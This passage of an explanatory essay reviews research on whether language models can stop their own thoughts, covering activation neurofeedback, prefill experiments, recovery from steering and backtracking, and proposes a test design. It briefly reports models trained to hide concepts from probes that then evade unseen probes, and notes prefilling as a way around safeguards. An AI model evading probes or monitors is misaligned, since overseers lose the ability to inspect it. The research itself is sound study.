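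Baldelli and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence of control because, with the sentence fixed, only one of their hypotheses, changed processing, could explain them. This is a fair reading for the two Qwen models, but the random scores are an imperfect comparison. Real scores tend to stay similar from one turn to the next, so a model can get a run of good or bad news, while random scores vary more between turns. Good or bad news is a less likely explanation here than in the sentiment experiment, because most of the 42 scores had nothing to do with sentiment, but it can't be ruled out.

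Sham feedback would be a better comparison. The model would see scores from a session with another sentence, which would rise and fall like real feedback but have no connection with its own activations. Baldelli and colleagues decided against this because the choice of the other sentence would be arbitrary. Picking many sentences at random and averaging the results would largely solve that problem.

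It is also unclear how a model could learn to shift its activations when its words never change. Attention might let it draw on its activations from earlier copies of the sentence, along with the scores that followed them, and copy more from the turns that scored well. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the earlier copies while leaving the scores visible. If the gap disappeared, the model had probably been using its earlier activations, but if it remained, the scores alone could be causing it.

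A model that fails within one conversation might still be able to learn this kind of control. Li and colleagues point out that human neurofeedback usually takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons, and that people and animals have learned to control single neurons. In all these experiments on models, the weights stayed fixed. Training that changes the weights may be a closer equivalent. Baldelli and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to hide harmless concepts from probes could then evade probes that weren't used in training.

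## When models correct course without being told to

In the experiments on models so far, someone told the model what to think about, what to avoid or which way to move a score. A model with its own veto should sometimes stop a process without being told to, as a person does when they decide at the last moment not to send an angry email. The closest cases in models occur when an answer goes wrong partway through, because the model made a mistake or a researcher tampered with its text or activations. Even then, the model may only comment on the problem without stopping anything, or may correct it out of a habit learned in training.

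### Disowning a word

In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and say which word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

A model could reach this conclusion by rereading the sentence and judging "bread" an unlikely answer, or by checking the word against its earlier activations, which hold some record of what it was about to say. To test whether those activations mattered, Lindsey injected the concept vector for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. The text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intended more often and sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

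Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. In one control, the injected vector represented a different word, to check whether any disturbance would make the model more likely to accept the prefilled word. In another control, injecting the vector after the prefilled word, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, since the injection might have made it misread the text as about bread.

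The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the answer with the earlier record of the model's plan. Post-training may favour this check because people often use prefilled text to get around a model's safeguards.

The result suggests that the model keeps a record of what it was about to say, which it could use to notice that an answer is going off course. But the model doesn't stop itself here, since the word is already in the answer and the model denies intending it only when asked.

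Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, investigated when this comparison happens. They told Llama 3.1 70B to answer an open question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. For example, when the question was "Think of a food", the prefilled text began "Haggis is". They then replaced what the model had stored about the question (the keys and values that attention heads read) with what it would have stored for "Describe haggis". Before the swap, the model's probability of reporting a prefill was between 56 and 99 per cent across five topics. Afterwards, it was 16 per cent in one topic and below 1 per cent in the other four.

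The swap worked even when made after the answer had finished, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make this comparison when it has to report the result, not continuously while it writes. Unplanned text also automatically made the model less certain about the words that followed, but the explicit check did not depend on the representations of surprise behind that reaction.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested how models respond, without being asked, to tampering with their output. As 19 open models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word. All the models became less certain about the next words, though almost any text predictor would after an odd word. Depending on the model, 62 to 97 per cent of answers became incoherent, repetitive or stuck on the odd word, and the model remarked on the word in 1 to 46 per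 cent. The correct answer still appeared in 12 to 48 per cent. Gemma 4 31B, for example, named Australia's capital as "Canoeberra" and then wrote, "Wait, I mean Canberra." In fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers, the model said that someone or something had substituted a word.

### An objection that the model does not act on

A better sign of a veto would be a model that objects to what it is writing and stops. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes where there is no generally accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Where the model had a clear preference, they then prefilled its answer with the option it had rejected. Immediately after that option, the J-lens, which shows the words an activation disposes a model to say, detected a strong "BUT".

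The word "BUT" was much weaker in the base model, and also when the prefilled text gave the assistant's preferred option, a factual error, or an implausible choice by someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner who wants higher food prices. It therefore seems to reflect a conflict with the assistant's own preferences. However, in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. In another 11 per cent it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it backtracked only to say that it had no preferences.

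The model registered a conflict but rarely stopped. Even the 11 per cent are doubtful, because the model may have treated "Option B" as a complete answer. It could clearly abandon a prefilled answer, though. When that answer was a factual error or an implausible choice, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or ended its turn. A likely explanation for the difference is that training teaches assistants to correct errors but gives them less reason to insist on an opinion about a contested question.

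*When the Seam Shows* (Parker, 2026) describes another case, a training transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the correct answer to a mathematics problem but could not write it. The model wrote that a demon had possessed it. According to a comment by the model in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Driven*, a memorised wrong answer had overridden the right one. The behaviour resembles that of the patient with anarchic hand syndrome, who knew what her hand was doing but could not stop it.

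### Recovering from steering

Models sometimes break off an answer that is going wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an irrelevant concept at every token. They took the concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features. When they boosted a feature for body positions, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering continued.

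To measure how often this happened, they had another model look for explicit restarts and score each attempt for relevance. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2 per cent of answers. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
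| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track after going off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The 26 features are those whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting random features to zero did not reduce recovery, so these features do seem to contribute to it, but about three quarters of the restarts still happened without them. Only about half of the 26 were more active when the answer didn't fit the question, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text. The last row shows that the model restarts over four times as often when told to watch for the problem.

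The steering itself might have triggered the restarts, since models can sometimes detect an injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, identified features involved in this detection. McKenzie and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the model reads what it has written and finds it off topic. They prefilled the same model with the beginnings of steered answers, without steering it. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect anything unusual in its activations.

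It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic while the steering continues. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started from nothing, and 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage. Text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that earlier on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. This may overstate the unexplained part, because the 54.5 comes from episodes selected for having improved, while the 30.4 comes from continuations that were not selected for success.

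Of all these cases, recovery from steering comes closest to Metzinger's idea of terminating a process that is under way. The model stopped partway through an off-topic answer without being told to. But the original question was still in the prompt, so the model was also following instructions when it returned to probability. And although it stopped the off-topic writing, the steering still affected the corrected answer, which included an irrelevant law from optics.

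### What makes reasoning models write "wait"

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "But" and then check or revise their work, which researchers call backtracking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models on problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84 to 89 per cent of reasoning texts, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times. At least half of the proposals before the final one were immediately followed by a backtracking word. This suggests that the models usually interrupted themselves to check an answer and then returned to the same one.

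Low confidence seems to be one trigger for correcting course. Cheng and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, and they used the difference in activations between high and low ratings as a direction for confidence. Steering towards high confidence, starting at one of the earlier proposals, reduced the number of further proposals by 4.2 on average and shortened the text by 1,323 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Steering towards low confidence added 4.8 proposals. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't establish that models normally rely on the direction this much. Models also sometimes stopped without sounding confident, writing that they had already spent a lot of time on the problem.

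Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, had a base model read a reasoning model's text and found another direction in its activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked. Adding this direction made the reasoning model backtrack but didn't have that effect on the base model, so training apparently attached a new response to a signal the base model already had. The signal alone doesn't determine when a model backtracks, because it was often present without backtracking and sometimes absent when backtracking occurred.

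In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), Troitskii, Pal and colleagues found features that make a model more likely to write "wait" and others that make it less likely. They tested steering on only one prompt, where weakening some of the features that promote "wait" removed the word from the model's reasoning.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports backtracking in models that reason through successive activations instead of writing text. In 32 per cent of problems, one answer led for at least three steps, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. In 72 per cent of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Switching answers this way is closer to changing a thought than writing "wait" is. But the new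 answer may have gained more support without any process stopping the old one.

Accuracy was 34 per cent higher on problems where these models switched. By contrast, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that changes of direction in written reasoning were rare and generally associated with lower accuracy. Neither comparison shows whether changing course helped, because models may change course more often on some kinds of problem than on others.

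### How far training explains the corrections

Training explains much of the backtracking in reasoning models. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in post-training data. The median example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models.

Tsui also gave 14 models without reasoning training the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own prefilled answer. The difference in how well they recovered gives a "blind spot":

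blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer after 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 28 per cent of its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65 per cent. The average across the 14 models was 64.5 per cent. The models often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't use it when the error was their own.

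Training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent without training. With this method, the researcher supplies the interruption and the model only has to continue from it.

Training explains the recoveries from steering less completely, because McKenzie and colleagues describe Llama 3.3 70B as a model that nobody had trained to correct itself. Its training data still presumably included many texts in which people correct themselves. When they trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise, so this training method, at least, did not make the model better at returning to the topic.

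## Do these tests show a mental veto or only compliance?

In most of the experiments so far, someone told a person or a model to change what was going on inside, and something inside changed. A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that they are evidence of a mental veto:

1. A researcher told the system to change an internal state, and the state changed.
2. The instruction caused the change.
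3. A change caused by an instruction shows that the system is sensitive to instructions. It does not show that the system has a power of its own to make or stop such changes.
4. A mental veto is a power of the system's own.
5. These results are therefore evidence of compliance, not of a mental veto.

Models could still have a veto despite this argument. A patient who raises an arm when a doctor asks is complying, but the request works only because the patient could have raised it unasked. A lamp also responds when someone presses its switch, but it can't turn itself on. So we can't tell from a response on command whether a language model is more like the patient or the lamp.

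### People were following instructions too

The best reply to the sceptic is that the same argument would discredit most of the evidence about people. Wegner's students, the participants in the think/no-think experiments and the people in the duel with the computer were all responding to an instruction or a signal, yet nobody concludes that they exercised no mental control.

People can also follow an instruction for reasons of their own. In *How to Think Several Thoughts at Once*, the philosopher Antonia Peacocke gives the example of a meditation teacher who asks the class to attend to the sound in the room. A student may attend to the sound in order to do what the teacher asked, and this single mental act carries out both intentions. The act is still the student's own, even though the teacher's request caused it.

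This reply removes a double standard, but it doesn't show that models have a veto. The meditation student presumably has some reason to obey, such as wanting to feel calmer, and could ignore the teacher. The experiments don't show whether a model has a comparable reason or could ignore its instructions. Any evidence that people deserve more credit than models has to come from something other than people's obedience.

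Some of the evidence that people have a mental veto comes from their disobedience. In the think/no-think task, some participants secretly rehearse the forbidden words because they hope to do well on a memory test, which shows that how people respond to an instruction depends on what they want. People also stop things without being told to. Participants in the marble task could choose whether to press the key, and many students in the white bear study distracted themselves although nobody had suggested it. The patient with anarchic hand syndrome shows what it is like to lose the ability to stop.

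Most of this evidence concerns movements. Of the experiments described earlier, only an unpublished study of emotions let people choose whether to suppress a mental state. Most people probably believe they can break off a thought because they have experienced doing it, but that experience is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) describes an experiment in which two people jointly moved a cursor across a screen of about 50 objects. One of them was secretly working with the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The other heard the name of that object through headphones 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. The shorter the time between the name and the stop, the more strongly people felt that they had intended to stop there. If people can feel that they intended a movement someone else forced,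 they can presumably also feel that they ended a daydream that ended by itself, as Metzinger suspects they often do.

Humans likely have a mental veto, because it would be strange if people could cancel a key press for reasons of their own but could never cut short a sentence in their heads. However, nobody has measured one well. The evidence is better for people than for models, mainly because people can disobey and can stop movements without being told to.

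### Whether a simple mechanism explains control away

Under Lindsey's tagging explanation, an instruction only marks a word as worth attending to or not, and attention heads then copy more or less of it. This might seem to leave nothing for the model to control.

Philosophers have long made a similar argument about people. Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argues that very little of our thinking is action. People can prepare for thoughts, but "the rest is waiting". For example, someone who wants to imagine a pink elephant can settle on the description, but must then wait for the image to arrive. Strawson compares this to throwing a dart, where the throw is an action but the dart's entry into the board is not. He argues that deliberation works the same way, since reasons for and against come to mind by themselves.

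Strawson allows a few genuine mental actions, including setting one's mind to a problem, dragging it back when it wanders, making it blank, and stopping. A mental veto could therefore exist even on his restrictive view.

Wayne Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, thinks Strawson can't consistently make these exceptions. Setting one's mind to a problem may consist of imagining key words or going over an inference, which Strawson has already classed as automatic. Strawson's reasoning would also rule out bodily action, because nobody who reaches for a glass chooses the angle of each joint. Wu takes this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

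His solution is that the same event can be controlled in one respect and automatic in another. A pianist who has mastered a piece controls which piece she plays, while her fingers find many of the notes automatically. The performance is hers because her intention selects it from everything else she could have done. Similarly, a mathematics student in an exam has thousands of facts in memory and could do many things with each of them. The intention to solve a particular problem brings the right axiom to mind, even though the student doesn't observe or direct the search.

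Seli reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a mental event counts as an action only when we produce it without doing anything else to bring it about, then Strawson's own examples don't count as actions either.

Finding a simple mechanism doesn't rule out control. Attention tagging is a way of selecting one word from many, and it would be unreasonable to require that a model also choose how strongly each head attends. Metzinger notes that we ascribe veto control to a whole person, not to the brain. Identifying the brain area involved doesn't show that a person lacks a veto, and identifying the attention heads involved wouldn't show that a model lacks one either.

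On Wu's account, tagging alone is not enough for control either, because the selection must come from an intention. In *Mental Action*, Peacocke illustrates what an intention adds with someone silently reciting a pledge, who keeps in mind what they are doing and corrects any word they get wrong. It isn't enough for an intention to cause the intended result. In an example she takes from Donald Davidson, a climber intends to drop his partner, and the thought makes him so nervous that he loses his grip. The partner falls, as the climber intended, but the climber does not let go intentionally.

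A model could produce the right result by setting a tag when it reads "don't" and never adjusting it, without guiding anything afterward. Adjusting the tag when the banned concept returned would be closer to control. Researchers could look for this by briefly injecting some of the "aquariums" vector halfway through the sentence. If the injected trace then disappeared faster under "don't think about aquariums" than after a neutral mention, the model would be correcting it.

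If only a user's words can set the tag, the mechanism explains compliance, but it could also explain a veto if the model can set the tag when it detects that a line of reasoning is unproductive.

### An intention that contains what it forbids

Suppression poses a further problem because the intention itself seems to get in the way. Peacocke argues that people who act directly on the intention not to think about a polar bear must fail. To act on it, they must think of what they are doing as not thinking about a polar bear, which is already a thought about a polar bear.

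Peacocke's argument differs from Wegner's ironic process theory. Wegner (2009) describes an unconscious monitor whose existence experiments would have to establish, but Peacocke's argument would hold even for a mind without one. His argument applies only while someone is acting directly on the intention, so it is consistent with evidence that people often keep a thought away fairly well for several minutes.

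In a note, Peacocke says that people can do other things that indirectly keep them from thinking of the bear. She cites the philosopher Alfred Mele on this kind of extended mental action. Many mental achievements seem to depend on such indirect methods. According to Wu, Mele holds that remembering is never an action, but people can still do things that help them remember a name, such as going through the alphabet. For the white bear, the indirect method is redirection. Someone absorbed in the red Volkswagen that Wegner and colleagues suggested doesn't need to keep the bear in mind.

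Another solution follows from Peacocke's wider account of intention. She points out that people can intend to decide where to have lunch without having a restaurant in mind. Similarly, someone in a think/no-think experiment can intend to keep out of mind whatever word was paired with "ordeal", and this intention doesn't contain the word itself, "roach".

Ending a thought is easier still. A person can decide to drop "this" without naming what "this" is, and no longer needs the intention once the thought has gone. But someone who must avoid thinking of polar bears for five minutes has to remember the rule the whole time. The puzzle therefore applies to long bans, but not to a veto that ends a single train of thought.

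The same problem affects models, since a test that requires no trace of the forbidden thought could fail a model for remembering its instructions. Giving the model only a cue for the thought, as in the think/no-think task, would avoid part of this problem.

### Whether there is any thought to stop

A veto, in Metzinger's sense, includes the ability to end a process already under way. A model copying a sentence about a clock may not have such a process to end. At each token, attention brings in varying amounts of information about aquariums from the prompt. A weak trace may mean only that the thought started weakly, which would be closer to never beginning a daydream than to ending one.

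A standard model can't stop partway through the calculation for a single token either, because it always runs through all its layers. It could only break off a process that extends over many tokens, such as a chain of reasoning or an explanation that is drifting off topic. The recoveries from steering, in which Llama 3.3 70B abandoned an off-topic answer and started again, are therefore more relevant than the aquarium experiment.

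Philosophical work on mind-wandering suggests a more cautious description of those recoveries. In *Mind-wandering is unguided attention* (2016), Irving proposes that people's attention is guided if they would feel pulled back when distracted. The philosophical guide *Mind-Wandering* describes two parts of this guidance: proactive control, which makes a student in a lecture more likely to attend to the lecturer, and regulatory control, which brings her back after a neighbour's texting has distracted her. Llama's return to the question looks like regulatory control, although nobody has shown that the model feels any pull.

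However, a person's attention can be guided even if he can't veto his thoughts. The guide gives the example of someone who keeps brooding over a fight. If shopping lists distract him for a moment, he feels pulled back to the fight, so his attention is guided, but he may be unable to stop brooding. A model that keeps returning to the question in its prompt might resemble him more than it resembles someone exercising self-control.

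Conversely, a bored student who lets her mind wander on purpose is not guiding her thoughts, but she can still stop them. The guide uses both cases against Metzinger's definition of mind-wandering as thought without veto control. They don't count against the veto itself, but they show that a test for it should check that the system can both return to a topic and abandon one that would otherwise have held its attention.

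*Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind*, a reply in the *Journal of Philosophy*, offers counterexamples meant to show that Irving's theory is both too weak and too strong. Peter Carruthers, in *Mental actions*, denies that mind-wandering is passive. He compares it to strolling through an unfamiliar city, where the walk has no overall goal but each turn is an action. He thinks the mind changes topic because of unconscious decisions to redirect attention.

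Carruthers also argues that decisions themselves are passive. In a simple laboratory choice, activity builds up in two groups of neurons, one for each option, and the decision occurs when activity in one group crosses a threshold. If he is right, even a person's decision to stop a thought is something that happens to them, and it would be unfair to require a model's decision to be more active than that. Researchers can avoid this dispute by examining what the system stops, when it stops, and whether it does so for a reason.

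### What a better test would require

Seven criteria follow from these arguments and the gaps in the earlier experiments. The last column gives the closest result so far, from people or models.

| Criterion | Explanation it would help rule out | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression below the mention baseline | The ban does no more than name the concept | Claude, when told that a concept was irrelevant |
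| Interruption of a process under way | The thought only started weakly | Llama's recoveries from steering |
| Specificity | The system suppressed everything | Neurofeedback that moved the target direction more than others |
| Lasting effect on later processing | The thought continued where the measurement missed it | Suppression-induced forgetting in people |
| Initiation without an order | Compliance | People's free choices in the marble task |
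| Ability to decline | The instruction alone fixes the response | People who rehearsed forbidden words |
| Accurate knowledge of the ability | The system has the ability but doesn't know it | People's reports of success, which partly matched their brain scans |

A system that only complies could meet the first four criteria, because they concern how well it stops a thought and not why. The criteria are still worth testing. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that bans might backfire in longer or more demanding tasks, so a model that passed in a short copying task might fail there.

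None of the criteria is necessary for a veto. A veto need not have a lasting effect on memory, for example, because someone can break off a thought and still remember it clearly.

Initiation without an order is the most important criterion for separating a veto from compliance. It should mean that nobody asked the system to stop and that the system had to work out for itself that stopping would help. It can't mean that the stopping had no cause, because everything a model does depends on a prompt and human actions have causes too. The aquarium prompts that promised punishment don't meet the criterion, because they amount to an indirect order.

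Declining also has to depend on a reason. A reasoning model that fails to write in capital letters when told to has disobeyed, but it hasn't declined if it would have failed whatever was at stake. The ability to decline matters, though it isn't part of the definition of a veto, because a system that can refuse an order to stop is more likely to be exercising a power of its own when it obeys.

Accurate knowledge of the ability is necessary for Metzinger's full mental autonomy, though perhaps not for the veto alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* sets out four conditions for a model's description of its own internal state to count as introspective:

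- The description is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state, so that it would change if the state did.
- The model doesn't work it out by reading its own output.
- It comes from an internal representation of the state *as* a state of the model, and isn't just the state spilling into words.

Lindsey says that the experiments do not directly demonstrate the last of these.

A model could say "I can stop thinking about bread" without meeting these conditions. It may have learned that assistants do what users ask, which could explain both its obedience and its description of itself. Even correct predictions about its own behaviour would not be enough. Lindsey cites Song and colleagues, who found that models predict themselves no better than expected, given that a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. A more convincing test would change the model's ability to suppress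 a thought and check whether its description of that ability changed too.

### An illustrative experiment

The following illustrative design adapts the think/no-think task to a language model and is meant to distinguish a veto from compliance. All its numbers are invented.

Researchers first train the model on 200 arbitrary word pairs, such as "ordeal" and "roach", until it recalls almost all of them. The pairs are then stored in its weights, so a prompt can cue "roach" without containing it. In each trial, the prompt shows the first word and asks the model to recall its partner silently and then copy a long, neutral passage. The researchers measure the trace of "roach" on a scale where 0 is the trace of a learned word whose cue did not appear and 100 is the average trace of "roach" in the first half of the passage. They use only trials in which the trace is clearly present by the end of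 that half, so that there is a process to stop.

Halfway through, a message interrupts the model with a puzzle to answer after it has finished copying. The puzzle asks for one of these:

- **A river beginning with "s".** The word "roach" makes no difference.
- **An insect beginning with "b".** The word "roach" could get in the way.
- **An insect beginning with "r".** The word "roach" is useful.

Some messages also tell the model to stop thinking of the partner, but don't name it. The table shows what average trace of "roach" in the second half of the passage would favour each reading.

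| Message halfway through | Only compliance | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| River puzzle, no order to stop | 40 | 40 |
| River puzzle, with an order to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Insect beginning with "b", no order to stop | 40 | 12 |
| Insect beginning with "r", with an order to stop | 10 | 45 |

In the river puzzle, the order lowers the trace from 40 to 10 whether the model is exercising a mental veto or only complying. Most existing experiments only compare the trace with and without the order. If the trace stayed at 40 despite the order, the model would not even be complying.

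The "b" puzzle tests initiation, because nobody has told the model to stop. On the veto reading, the model drops "roach" when the word becomes a hindrance. The trace is 28 points lower than with the river puzzle, which is the right comparison because preparing any answer might crowd out "roach" to some extent.

A sceptic could reply that "beetle" crowds out "roach" more than "Seine" does only because beetles and roaches are both insects. The researchers could check this by asking the model for the insect that makes honey. It would then prepare "bee", but would have little need to suppress "roach", which is a poor answer to that question. If the trace of "roach" fell as far as it did with "beetle", competition between insects would be the better explanation.

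Combining the "r" puzzle with an order to stop tests whether the model can decline the order. If it can, the trace for "roach" would stay high because the model keeps the word in mind to solve the puzzle. But the trace would also stay high if the model tried to obey and failed because the puzzle kept bringing the word back. To tell these apart, researchers could copy the run just after the message and ask the copy whether it intends to keep the word in mind. An answer of "yes, because I need it for the puzzle" would fit declining, while "no" followed by a high trace would suggest failure. The original run would continue undisturbed, which is impossible when questioning a person.

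A model might also show mixed results, dropping "roach" for the "b" puzzle without an order but always obeying an order to stop, even when the task required the word. Dropping the word without an order would still be evidence of a veto, since the model would have stopped a process for a reason it had worked out itself. Its constant obedience would also suggest that an instruction can override the model's other reasons.

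A test of specificity could have the model recall two partners at the start, such as "roach" and "violin". If "roach" fell to 12 for the "b" puzzle while "violin" stayed near 40, the model would have dropped only the word that interfered. If both fell to 12, the model might just have put more effort into the puzzle and dropped everything else.

Testing whether the model knows its own ability to stop would require changing that ability. Suppose researchers find the attention heads that help it to stop and switch them off in half of the runs. The model gets a few practice trials, with nothing in the text to show how well it did, and then predicts whether it will succeed. If its success rate fell from 90 to 30 per cent and its predictions fell similarly, it would seem to have some access to its own ability. If it still predicted success 90 per cent of the time, its predictions would be a habit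 that didn't reflect its current ability.

Finally, the researchers could ask for each partner with a new reminder, such as "insect – r". If the model recalled 90 per cent of the words it had not used in the experiment but only 80 per cent of those it had stopped, stopping would have had a lasting effect. The model's weights don't change during the experiment, so any effect would have to come from the earlier conversation and would disappear in a new one. Finding no effect would therefore be weaker evidence against a veto in a model than in a person.
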